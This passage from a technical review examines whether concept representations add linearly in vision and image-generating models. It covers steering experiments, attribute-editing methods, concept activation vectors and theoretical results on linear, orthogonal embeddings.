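Reusing attribute vectors also makes combinations overlap. Suppose "red", "square" and "triangle" are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and combinations are formed by adding them. The cosine similarity between "red square" and "red triangle" is then 0.5, so a model that detects red squares may respond partly to a red triangle.

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of overlap predicts errors in three models that answer questions about images: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, they collected activations from images showing only that object, in different positions. They averaged each object's activations, subtracted the overall mean, and rescaled the result to length 1.

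Vectors for objects with the same colour or shape were more similar than vectors for objects that shared neither. In Gemma, the three groups of similarities did not overlap. Similarity depended mainly on whether two objects shared an attribute rather than on which one, as expected if the vectors were close to sums. But the toy example shows that this pattern can occur despite a small interaction, so the similarities don't show that the vectors are exact sums.

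Savietto and colleagues then tested the models on images with 2 to 40 coloured shapes, asking whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was present. For each image, they found the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and that of any other shape. In all three models, accuracy was lower when this similarity was higher, with correlations from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. The models tended to miss a purple heart among similar shapes, or to report one when the image contained only a purple star and a blue heart.

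These correlations are high partly because each point averages many trials, which removes much of the noise. Crowding may also contribute, because an image with more shapes is more likely to contain one that closely resembles the target. The test would be more convincing if the number of shapes stayed fixed while their similarity varied. Even then, sharing a colour could make the task harder for some reason other than the overlap between vectors.

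A second task provides better evidence because it compares the vectors with another explanation. The models chose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares best matched a target colour. The researchers predicted each model's confidence in two ways, from distances on a colour wheel and from similarities between the model's colour vectors. The correlation between predicted and actual confidence was 0.60 to 0.66 for the colour wheel and 0.78 to 0.84 for the vectors. The vectors therefore captured something about the models beyond how different the colours were on the wheel. Both methods correctly predicted which square a model would choose about 70–75% of the time, so the vectors were not clearly better at predicting choices.

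Features can also overlap in a single unit. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues showed 500 images to CLIP, each with up to five simple shapes, and recorded the activations of 24,576 units. One unit in layer 16 responded strongly to circles, squares and pink. They then measured how often pairs of features activated the same units, focusing on the 1,000 most selective units. Pairs that shared more units had closer average embeddings, and a simple classifier confused them more often, though the researchers describe the correlation as weak.

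This result has little direct bearing on additivity. A unit can respond to both circles and squares and still be exactly additive, if its activation is the amount of circle plus the amount of square. Interference could still make circle and square hard to tell apart, but interference isn't an interaction term. The classifier's errors also concerned features such as circle and square, not which colour belonged to which shape, so they are only indirect evidence about binding.

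### Replacing colours and whole objects

Correlations can't show whether a model uses these vectors, so Savietto and colleagues also changed activations directly. If an image contains concept A and the experimenter wants the model to report B, each token's activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B.

For example, if a token has a component of 2 along "red", the edit subtracts 2 times the red vector and adds 2 times the blue vector. Tokens with no red component stay the same.

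They first tried this with colours in 60 real photographs, although the vectors came from synthetic shapes. The new colour appeared in 84.7% of Qwen's answers, 88.4% of InternVL's and 95.7% of Gemma's. With vectors from linear classifiers, the rates fell to 3.7%, 61.1% and 3.7%. This fits the distinction between directions that detect a concept and directions that write it.

The test with whole objects was stricter. After an edit from a red square to a blue triangle, the model had to report the blue triangle, stop reporting the red square, and still report a third object correctly. Vectors from averages succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen, 75.3% for Gemma and 35.9% for InternVL, while vectors from classifiers succeeded in at most 2%. Projecting the classifiers' vectors onto the ten dimensions that a sum of colours and shapes would need raised their success rates to 44.2% for Qwen, 17.9%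 for Gemma and 46.8% for InternVL. The additive structure therefore seems to capture much of what the models use.

Savietto and colleagues interpret the success of the averages as a sign that binding is additive, but position could explain it just as well. The edit changes each of the 256 image tokens in proportion to its component along "red square", which is probably largest where the red square is. The blue triangle then appears there, and the third object, which is on other tokens, stays mostly unchanged. This explanation requires the vectors to add at each position, but it doesn't require a single sum that encodes which colour belongs to which shape. A third object that is also red or square would be the hardest case, because its tokens would also have a component along "red square" and the edit would partly recolour or reshape it.

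## Adding concept directions inside models that generate or describe images

An experimenter can also put two concepts into a model directly. They take an activation from partway through the model, or a latent code (the list of numbers from which a generator builds an image), call it z, and replace it with

z′ = z + αu + βv.

Adding directions u and v, for concepts A and B, tests the steering claim. The coefficients α and β set how strongly to add each direction. The remaining layers then run as usual and produce a picture or a written answer.

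To see how the later layers respond, let g(z) be a measurement of the final output, such as a smile detector's score for the generated face. The interaction term is then

g(z + αu + βv) − g(z + αu) − g(z + βv) + g(z).

An interaction is different from a side effect. Suppose a "smile" edit alone raises a makeup score by 0.5, which is a side effect, and a "makeup" edit alone raises it by 2. If both edits together raise the score by 2.5, the sum of their separate effects, the interaction is zero. If they raise it by 4, the interaction is 1.5.

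### From latent codes to diffusion models

Before diffusion models, researchers looked for such directions in the latent spaces of two earlier kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders, as *SliderEdit* (2025) recounts. One simple recipe is to collect the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces and subtract one average from the other:

d = mean(z | smiling) − mean(z | not smiling).

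*Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) applies this method to a newer type of generator and reports results at α = 3, which moves each face by three times the average gap between the two groups.

Researchers can add a direction at several places in a diffusion model, including the encoded prompt and the activations of the denoising network. Some methods train a separate "slider" for each attribute, while others take directions from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes age and expression as standard targets for editing in image generators, and predicts that left and right will be the hardest concept to steer.

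### Two edits in one picture

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, measured single and joint edits. They trained one SAE on 52,000 text samples covering 52 facial attributes, using activations from the two text encoders of SDXL, a diffusion model. To add "smile", they encode the word, multiply the resulting code by a strength λ, decode it and add the result to the prompt's activation x:

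x′ = x + W_dec(λ z_smile).

Because the decoding step is linear, adding two such edits is the same as decoding the sum of their scaled codes.

Ye and colleagues checked whether the person still looked the same after each edit by comparing the images before and after with a face-recognition network. Higher scores mean more similar faces. ConceptSlider and AttributeControl are two earlier methods that train a slider for each attribute.

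| Edit | All-in-One Slider | ConceptSlider | AttributeControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Smile | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Makeup | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Old + smile | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Old + makeup | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Smile + makeup | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

With AttributeControl, combining "old" and "smile" changed the face much more than either edit alone. With the All-in-One Slider, the combined edit preserved the face better than "smile" alone, which is surprising if each edit still has its full effect. The two directions might partly cancel, or each attribute might appear more weakly in the combined edit.

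As a second measure, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL rated how well each edit matched the request, whether it preserved the person's identity and how natural it looked. The All-in-One Slider had the highest average rating for all three pairs, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. Because the average combines the three ratings, an image with no visible smile could still score well by looking natural and preserving the face. Separate success rates for "old" and "smile" would be more informative.

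*SAEdit* (2025) shows joint edits in a more useful format, a grid in which the smile edit gets stronger along one axis and the glasses edit along the other. The corners show the face with neither edit, with each alone and with both, which are the four cases in the interaction term. Apart from these edits, the face and background appear to stay the same across the grid. However, glasses and a smile change different parts of a face, so this pair is an easy test of additivity, and the evidence consists of selected pictures.

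Adding two directions to a picture of two people raises the binding problem again, since "laugh" plus "old" doesn't specify who should laugh. *SAEdit* applies "laugh" to the woman and "old" to the man. Ye and colleagues trained an extra module on 4,000 pairs of sentences to direct each attribute to the right person. Both methods supply the information about which attribute belongs to which person, so their success doesn't show that a plain sum would contain it.

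Other studies combine a wider range of concepts. *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026) extracts identity directions from pictures of a dog, a woman and a mosaic cat, then combines them with directions for glasses, a hat, a necklace or fog. *Steering Fields* (2026) blends concepts that rarely occur together, such as a tiger and a pizza, or an anvil and headphones. Its examples merge the two concepts into one image, so they show that a generator can produce unusual combinations but not that it would draw two separate objects.

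*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) gives each concept its own block of ten entries in the SAE's code. To remove a concept, the researchers set its block to zero. They inspected more than 50 images in which they had changed the hair colour, and all had the right colour. Even with 50 successes out of 50, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, and the inspection covered only hair colour.

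*PolySAE* (2026) reports a larger test, on a text model. It adds the sum of two SAE directions to the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, and checks whether a word for the combined concept becomes more likely. Across 27 combined concepts with 12 prompts each, the word's rank among possible next words improved in 230 of 324 cases and got worse in only 3. On average, PolySAE's directions also did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. But a word can rise in the ranking without appearing in the text. The test also compared the sum only with no steering and with the ordinary SAE, not with each direction alone, so it doesn't show whether both directions were needed.

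When adding two concept directions, u and v, fails to produce both concepts, the model may be unable to combine them, or u + v may be the wrong vector. The method in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) could help distinguish these cases. It optimises a single vector using images that contain the whole combination, then adds that vector to the encoded prompt or to the middle of the diffusion network. If this vector produces the combination and u + v doesn't, the sum is the wrong vector.

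### Strength and side effects

Very weak edits change little, while very strong ones change things that should stay the same. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) therefore searches automatically for a usable range of strengths. It also finds that the result depends on which word's token the vector is added to. A "smile" vector, for example, should go on the token for "man". Ye and colleagues show edits at strengths between about 0.15 and 0.30, where higher values made attributes more visible but changed the face more, especially for "old". *Concept Steerers* (2025) reports that strong edits sometimes changed other parts of the image, such as the style of a bench.

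Unwanted changes can also come from the direction itself. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) points out that directions for different facial attributes are often not at right angles, so moving along one also moves along another. In an example from *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), an earlier method that added bangs to a man's face also added traces of makeup and changed his identity. Such a side effect can be perfectly additive, but it still makes a joint edit harder to interpret because part of the second concept may come from the first direction.

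In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on a larger scale. They steered diffusion transformers with one SAE direction at a time in 1,000 test cases, such as turning a dress red or a table wooden. A mask limited each edit to the target object. They measured how much closer the object came to the description and how much the rest of the image changed.

The results use the best strength for each case, which probably makes them look better than a fixed strength would. A single direction achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a reference direction, which was the difference in activations between images generated with and without the target attribute. But in one red-dress example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 of the typical activation length nearly doubled the change outside the dress without making the dress a better match. So masking an edit doesn't guarantee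 that its effects stay inside the mask.

Adding two concept directions together usually changes the activation more than adding either one alone. Two edits of length L at right angles together move the activation by √2·L, or about 1.41L. If the picture deteriorates, the cause may be this larger change rather than an interaction between the concepts. A fair test would therefore include each direction alone at 1.41 times its usual strength, and a joint edit with both strengths reduced so that the total change has length L.

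Another way to limit interference between vectors is to adjust each vector's strength to the input. *SHIFT* (2026) multiplies the strength by a "gate" that falls to zero when the prompt is unrelated to the concept. The gate is optional when removing one concept, but *SHIFT* uses it when combining several vectors. α and β then depend on the input, so the results don't test one fixed sum.

### Decoder-as-a-Probe

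Steering can also change a model's answers about an image. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that consist of a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors called visual tokens. The language model, or decoder, takes these tokens and a question as input and predicts the answer.

The method finds directions from the decoder's derivatives. For a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?", it computes how the decoder's final activation changes when the object's average visual token v̂ changes slightly. Averaging over a few images gives a matrix J. If w_t is the vector with which the model scores the word t, the direction from one answer to another is

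δ = Jᵀ(w_target − w_source).

To make the model report the target, the method changes every visual token vᵢ on the object:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + α‖v̂‖ δ/‖δ‖.

At α = 1, the change is as long as v̂ itself, so this is a large edit.

De Senneville and colleagues tested single edits on Qwen3-VL-4B, an openly available model, using photographs with labelled attributes. An edit succeeded if the target became the model's top answer to a reworded question. They compared the method with trained linear classifiers, which had 16 times as many example images:

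| Attribute | Decoder-as-a-Probe, 16 images per concept | Linear classifier, 256 images per concept | Decoder-as-a-Probe, concepts absent from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 83.5% | 57.0% | 25.2% |
| Material | 82.2% | 50.7% | 42.3% |
| Shape | 86.3% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| Activity | 80.3% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| Object name | 43.8% | 5.0% | 20.7% |

Each method's strength was set so that 40% of its edits succeeded, which allowed a fair comparison of side effects. In a test of 570 attributes, Decoder-as-a-Probe flipped 2.6% of the model's yes-or-no answers about unrelated attributes, compared to 6.2% for the classifiers. It changed the name of the object in 4.7% of cases, compared to 16.8% for the classifiers.

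There is much less evidence on combined concepts. De Senneville and colleagues steer several attributes at once by adding the attributes' unit-length directions. In one example, they changed two attributes of a taxi and added two more, all on the same visual tokens, and the model's answer mentioned all four. They say they selected this example, and they don't give a success rate for joint edits. With four edits and an indirect question, the model may not mention every concept, and the result depends on the prompt's wording.

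The taxi example also suggests that the output can depend on the combination of concepts. One of the edits made the model treat the taxi as parked, although the photograph still showed motion blur. The output then included an invented cause for the blur. Only a taxi that is both parked and blurred needs such an explanation, so adding the separate effects of the two concepts would probably not produce it.

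The edits' effects on each answer's score would add if the linear approximation were exact, but it is rough. When the answer could be any word, the approximation's top answer matched the model's only about a third of the time, so the success of single edits gives little reason to expect the effects of four large edits to add.

### Why a good detector can be a bad vector to add

In the edits to coloured shapes described earlier, vectors from averages worked much better than vectors from classifiers. A small example shows how this can happen. Let s be the amount of a concept, such as stripes, and d the amount of a distractor, such as brightness. A layer has two units:

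x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d.

The detecting direction (1, −1) gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so it measures stripes exactly. But adding it to the activation raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1, which raises s by 2 and lowers d by 1. The image becomes more striped but also darker. Adding the writing direction (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged. Adding half the detecting direction also raises s by 1, but it still lowers d by 0.5, so changing the strength doesn't solve the problem.

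The problem grows when two concepts share a distractor. Add a third unit, x₃ = t + d, where t is the amount of a second concept. The detecting directions are now (1, −1, 0) for s and (0, −1, 1) for t:

| Vector added | Change in s | Change in t | Change in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting direction for s | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Detecting direction for t | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Both detecting directions | +3 | +3 | −2 |
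| Both writing directions | +1 | +1 | 0 |

This layer is linear, so the interaction between the edits is zero. Yet each detecting direction also produces some of the other concept, and the two together distort d twice as much as either does alone. An experimenter who saw a very dark image might wrongly conclude that the concepts interact.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, address this problem with pattern-based CAVs. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label from the activation. A pattern-based CAV comes from predicting the activation from the label:

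a(x) ≈ t·h + b,

where a(x) is the activation, t is now the label (+1 or −1), h is the CAV and b is a constant vector. The best h is the covariance of a(x) and t divided by the variance of t. It points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it, just as in the recipe for smiling faces. In the two-unit layer, it points along (1, 0) if d is the same on average in both groups.

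To test the method, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed in one concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands and changed one body part of synthetic birds. The difference between each pair's activations showed what the concept changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, pattern-based CAVs aligned more closely with these differences than ordinary CAVs did, but ordinary CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

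This measure is also relevant to the activation claim. If a timestamp changed the activations in exactly the same way in every photograph, one vector could have a cosine similarity of 1 with every difference. A lower average could mean that the CAV is inaccurate or that the timestamp's effect depends on the rest of the image.

Pattern-based CAVs still include anything that tends to occur with the concept. Suppose images with stripes are also brighter, with d higher by 1 on average. The difference in means then points along (2, 1), so adding it adds brightness as well as stripes, while (1, −1) still detects stripes perfectly.

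Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn a direction that detects each concept together with one that writes it, without using labels. They call the detecting direction the "decoding direction", although the directions in an SAE's decoder are the ones that write concepts. The method finds detecting directions by grouping activations that point in similar directions, then estimates a writing direction for each. It also uses the network's weights to favour concepts that influence its predictions.

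Doumanoglou and colleagues recovered the correct pairs from synthetic data. In real vision networks, they checked the writing directions with a test based on activation maximisation and found them reliable. Their method assumes that an activation is a sum of concept contributions plus noise, so it doesn't independently confirm that concepts add, though it can help find better vectors for an addition experiment.

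*D-Scope* reveals a related problem with SAE features. Xu and colleagues choose a feature by looking at the image patches that activate it, then add its writing direction. When they searched for "red dress", they often got better results by first subtracting the text embedding of "dress" to focus the search on "red". This increased the average improvement by 40% and 44% in two settings and by 11% in the third, but it didn't consistently reduce changes outside the object. They suggest that the patches show what activates a feature, while the side effects depend on what its direction writes.

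Decoder-as-a-Probe finds another kind of direction, the one that should change the answer most for an edit of a given length. In the two-unit layer, if the decoder's answer depends on x₁ − x₂, this direction is (1, −1). It raises this difference by about 1.41 per unit of length, compared to 1 for the writing direction. Edits can therefore have a high success rate even if they create activations that no photograph would produce.

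A change in a model's answer doesn't imply that the usual visual evidence for the concept is present in the image. De Senneville and colleagues edited the pixels of a photograph of a dress so slightly that people could not see the difference, but a model then answered that the dress was not in good condition.

### What a successful edit says about a classifier

A joint edit that reliably produces both concepts is good evidence that the generator's later layers can produce both from one activation, and that the chosen directions cause them to do so. If each direction alone produces only its own concept, the result is also good evidence that the generator doesn't need a separate vector for that combination.

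A generator can draw both concepts from the activation z + αu + βv even if a real image of both has a different activation. In the three-unit layer from the first section, adding the separate changes for A and B to the blank activation gives (3, 3, 0), while a real image with both concepts gives (3, 3, 1). A generator that draws A whenever unit 1 is above 2, and B whenever unit 2 is above 2, would draw both concepts from either activation. The picture wouldn't reveal the interaction in unit 3, but a classifier could still use that unit.

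Generators are also trained to produce plausible images, so their later layers may correct an unusual activation, much as a strong image prior does in feature visualisation. A generator and a classifier are usually different networks with different training, so even if "old" and "smile" add perfectly in SDXL's text encoders, an image classifier may not represent an old smiling face as the sum of the two concepts.

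Steering can still help test the classifier. The experimenter could generate the four images required for the interaction term from the same starting noise and run them through the classifier. This would produce closely matched images without photography. The experimenter would first have to check that each edit changed only its own concept, since an unwanted change in lighting or identity could also produce an interaction.

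A similar test would work inside the generator. Xu and colleagues' reference direction is the difference between the activations for an ordinary prompt and for one that includes the target attribute. An experimenter could compute this difference for "old", for "smiling" and for "old and smiling", using the same noise each time. If the third difference equals the sum of the other two, the activations add at that layer. If it doesn't, but adding the first two differences together still produces an old smiling face, the later layers are insensitive to the error.

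## Theories of when concept activations should add

Vision networks contain many non-linear steps, so it isn't obvious that the activations for two concepts should ever add. Several theories propose conditions under which they should. Their predictions are mostly the same for concepts of different kinds, such as a texture and an object, but differ more for concepts of the same kind, such as two animals.

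### Having a direction and adding

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions whose contributions add. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) describes a weaker version, which is only that some directions in activation space correspond to interpretable features.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a post about the vision model DINOv2, give a formal definition. An activation a satisfies the hypothesis if

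a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c,

where each d is a direction of length 1 and each z is a coefficient. There must be many more directions than dimensions, the cosine between any two directions must be small, and only a few coefficients can differ from zero.

This definition doesn't guarantee that concepts add, because it leaves open how the coefficients depend on the image. Suppose concept A alone gives activation d₁, concept B alone gives d₂, and both together give ½d₁ + ½d₂. Each concept has a fixed direction, but the network averages them. The dictionary could also contain a third direction that is active only when A and B are both present. Additivity requires A's coefficient to stay the same whatever else is in the image, with no extra direction for the combination. A linear classifier that detects elephants is evidence that "elephant" has a direction, but it is little evidence of whether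 the elephant's contribution changes when a ball appears.

### From world variables to activations

Klindt and colleagues offer a reason to expect the stronger property. They describe a scene by a list of variables z, where entry 42, for example, might be 1 if there is an elephant and 0 otherwise. As in their elephant test, h(z) = f(g(z)), where g generates the image and f is the network.

The function g is not additive. Adding the pixels of an elephant picture and a ball picture gives a blurry mixture, not a scene with both objects. But h could still be additive:

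h(z₁ + z₂) = h(z₁) + h(z₂) for all z₁ and z₂.

If h is also continuous, this makes it linear. The network would then undo the non-linearity of image formation, leaving only a linear map. A constant baseline does not matter, because it cancels in the interaction term.

To explain why training might make h linear, Klindt and colleagues use a theorem from Reizinger and colleagues about image classifiers. In simplified form, it assumes:

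- The variables z form a point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the layer that feeds the classifier also has d units.
- Each image belongs to exactly one class. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and there are enough classes, spread widely enough.
- Within a class, the probability of z is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), so images cluster evenly around the centre. A larger κ means tighter clusters.
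- Two different values of z never give the same image.
- The network f is continuous and, together with a linear classifier, reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

Under these assumptions, h is linear. A short calculation shows why, in the case where all classes are equally common. The true probability of class c for a given z is then proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). The classifier's probability is proportional to exp(β w_c·h(z)), where w_c is its weight vector for class c and β is a scale. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match, so for any two classes c and c′,

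β(w_c − w_c′)·h(z) = κ(v_c − v_c′)·z.

The right-hand side is linear in z. With enough classes in different directions, these equations determine h(z), so h must be linear too. The result therefore depends on both the classifier being linear and the true log-odds of any two classes being linear in the variables.

Reizinger and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations by measuring how well a linear map could recover the true variables from the activations. The map recovered 99.8% of their variation with 5 variables, 97.2% with 10 and 82.1% with 20. With 5 variables in very tight clusters, this fell to 65.5%. When they broke the assumption about the distribution, recovery fell to 85.4% for a Laplace distribution but was 99.6% for a normal distribution, so this assumption may not need to hold exactly.

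They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on synthetic and laboratory images with known variables, such as position and size. A linear decoder's estimates of these variables had correlations of 0.71 to 1.00 with the true values. These results are weaker evidence for additivity than the simulations, because the layer had 512 units for only a few variables. A linear decoder could recover every variable perfectly even if a spare unit responded only to a combination, like unit 3 in the first section's example. The simulations had as many units as variables, so none was spare. The same caveat applies to their tests on ImageNet photographs, where linear decoders recovered most of the labelled factors better than chance.

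### Whether the theorem covers two objects

The theorem doesn't directly cover a picture of an elephant and a ball. If z_A and z_B are points on the sphere at right angles to each other, their sum has length 1.41 and lies off the sphere, where the theorem says nothing. Suppose the scene with both objects instead corresponds to the sum rescaled to length 1. A linear h then gives

f(AB) = 0.71 × [f(A) + f(B)],

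which is between the average and the sum.

The interaction term could still be zero, but only if z_AB − z_A − z_B + z_blank = 0, which means that the four scenes form a parallelogram. If the scenes lie on a sphere, the parallelogram must be a rectangle. The theorem shows that activations add if the world variables do, but it does not establish that the world variables for two objects add in real scenes.

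Another problem is that the theorem assumes each image belongs to one class. It therefore treats a point halfway between the "elephant" and "ball" centres as an image that is equally likely to belong to either class, rather than one that contains both. The theorem also rules out two different scenes giving the same image, but this happens when an elephant completely hides a ball, because the image is the same as one of the elephant alone.

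Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions differ from the theorem's. They assume a long list of mostly zero variables in flat space, and a layer with fewer units than there are variables. A linear map can still keep sparse lists distinct under these conditions, though not every possible list. According to the theory of compressed sensing, which concerns recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a layer of M units can encode N variables with at most K active if M is larger than a constant times K log(N/K). Ignoring the constant, a million variables need about 216 units if 20 are active and about 921 if 100 are active, so a layer of 512 units would be enough for the first case but not the second. This result assumes that h is already linear, so it can't replace the missing part of the theorem.

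The theorem also covers only the layer that feeds the classifier, whereas feature visualisation often targets earlier layers, and real training may not reach the lowest possible loss. The theorem therefore explains well how a non-linear network can develop linear concept directions, but it gives much less support to the claim that the concept activations for two objects add.

### What unseen combinations require

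*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* examines what embeddings must look like if a model can recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. The possible combinations of concepts form a grid. If the concepts are "elephant present" and "ball present", the grid consists of exactly the four images in the interaction term, so this theory does cover two objects.

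The encoder stays fixed, and linear classifiers learn to read each concept from embeddings of some of the combinations. The proof assumes three conditions:

- Divisibility: the classifiers can assign every combination to some region of the embedding space.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all the others.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

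The theorem covers concepts with two values each, and classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. With k concepts, the permitted sets can be either all sets of just over half the combinations, or all sets made up of one starting combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. Under these conditions, each embedding is exactly a sum of one vector per concept, and the changes for different concepts are at right angles. Conversely, embeddings with this structure satisfy the conditions.

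For two concepts, each permitted set has three of the four combinations. Take red and blue squares and triangles. The main steps of the proof are:

1. Gradient descent approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the two classes. If the training set is a red square, a red triangle and a blue square, the blue square is the only blue image, so it lies exactly on the edge of the margin.
2. Each of the four images is the only one of its colour in some training set. Stability makes the colour classifier the same every time, so all four images lie on the edge. The colour score therefore depends only on colour, and by the same reasoning the shape score depends only on shape.
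3. The weight vector of the colour classifier is parallel to the shortest line from the blue square to the segment between the two red images. Comparing shape scores across two training sets shows that this line must end at the red square.
4. The difference between the blue and red squares is therefore parallel to the weight vector, and the margin fixes its length. The same is true of the triangles, so recolouring adds the same vector to both shapes, and the interaction term is zero.
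5. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so the shape change is at right angles to the colour change.

Stability does much of the work here. Consider these embeddings:

| | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Blue | (4, 0) | (5, 4) |

The interaction term is (1, 0), a quarter of the length of the colour change for squares. But if we train widest-margin classifiers for colour and shape on any three of these embeddings, they classify the fourth correctly. Stability fails, however, because the boundary between red and blue on the first unit is at 2 if we leave out the blue triangle and at 2.5 if we leave out the blue square. So a model can recognise every unseen combination despite a clear interaction, if we don't require identical probabilities. The paper calls stability an idealisation that may hold only approximately, and notes that practical encoders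 are trained only once, on a single dataset.

### How closely real encoders fit

The same paper tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (a family of vision models trained without labels) on images with controlled combinations of concepts. It measured how much of the variation in the embeddings a sum of concept vectors could explain. It included only the part of the embedding that the linear classifiers use, and rescaled that part so that a few dominant directions couldn't inflate the result. Because of this rescaling, the scores aren't directly comparable to the percentages for CLIP in the section on colours and shapes.

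The sums explained 40–60% of the variation in trained encoders, compared to 12–42% in randomly initialised ones. Changes in different concepts had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared to 0.32 in a random encoder. Training therefore seems to move encoders towards the structure in the theorem, but a large part of their embeddings doesn't fit it.

To see whether this structure matters for performance, the researchers trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. On all three datasets, the classifiers were more accurate when the encoder's embeddings were more additive, and this held when the training share was much smaller or larger.

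This is a correlation between models that also differ in size and training data, so it doesn't show that making an embedding more additive would improve its accuracy. The additivity score also uses the directions found by the classifiers, so the two measures aren't fully independent.

### Interference between directions

The paper also proves that linear classifiers can read k concepts in every combination only if the embedding has at least k dimensions, even if each concept has only two values. A network that stores more concepts than it has dimensions therefore has to use directions that overlap slightly and rely on most concepts being absent at any one time.

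Suppose that all directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with each other. We read a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. If A and B are active and C is absent, the reading for C is

(d_A + d_B)·d_C = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

With ten active concepts, the reading for C is 1.0, as high as if C were present alone. More generally, if no cosine exceeds ε, k active concepts can produce a false reading of up to kε.

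The activations in this example still add exactly, so Klindt and colleagues define superposition as a linear map in which some concept vectors are not at right angles to each other.

The example is also worse than the usual case, because every error has the same sign. If each of the ten errors is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, they partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. The sum still reaches 0.5 or more in about 5% of cases, which produces many false readings if the network stores thousands of concepts.

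Sparse activity reduces the problem further. In the paper version of *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on DINOv2's 768-dimensional activations. The autoencoder used at most 8 directions for each image patch and still reproduced more than 88% of the variation. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, so eight of them would produce a typical error of about 0.1. A false reading of 0.5 would be nearly five times that size, and we would expect fewer than one of the 32,000 concepts to reach it.

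But Fel and colleagues found more pairs of highly similar directions in DINOv2 than random directions would produce, especially among concepts that serve the same task, such as detecting the borders of objects. Some concepts should therefore interfere much more than the random estimate suggests. A few directions that encode position were also active nearly everywhere, so activity wasn't entirely sparse. Some pairs of directions were almost opposite, which they interpret as two ends of one feature. Such a pair cancels when added, like "pointy" and "rounded" in the first section.

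Networks and researchers also have better ways to read activations than taking one dot product at a time. Sparse coding looks for a small set of directions that together explain the whole activation. In the example, A and B fully explain d_A + d_B, so C isn't needed. Klindt and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder's simple encoder can't always find the best sparse explanation.

A method that uses fewer resources is to subtract a threshold and set negative results to zero, as a ReLU can. This removes small errors, but it can create an interaction. With a threshold of 0.15, the false readings of 0.1 from A alone and 0.1 from B alone both become zero. When A and B occur together, the readings add to 0.2, which becomes 0.05. The next layer then receives a signal that appears only when both are present, even though the activations added exactly in the previous layer.

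### Concepts on circles and in several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on a single line. An object that turns through 360 degrees ends up where it started, so a network might represent its orientation θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). Reizinger and colleagues left periodic variables out of most of their image tests for this reason.

Adding two points on the circle doesn't represent both orientations. The points for 0 and 90 degrees are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their sum, (1, 1), points towards 45 degrees but is too long to lie on the circle. The points for 0 and 180 degrees cancel. Orientation can still add to a different concept, such as colour. If the activation is a colour vector plus a point on the circle, recolouring the object adds the same vector at every orientation.

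Symmetry can prevent concept activations from adding. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its activation must stay the same, but a heart looks different, so its activation should change if the network is sensitive to orientation. No single vector can then represent a quarter turn for both shapes, so shape and orientation must interact. dSprites, one of the datasets used to test CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, varies both shape and orientation. This interaction may therefore explain part of the variation that sums of concept vectors missed, and that part would not be a defect in the encoders.

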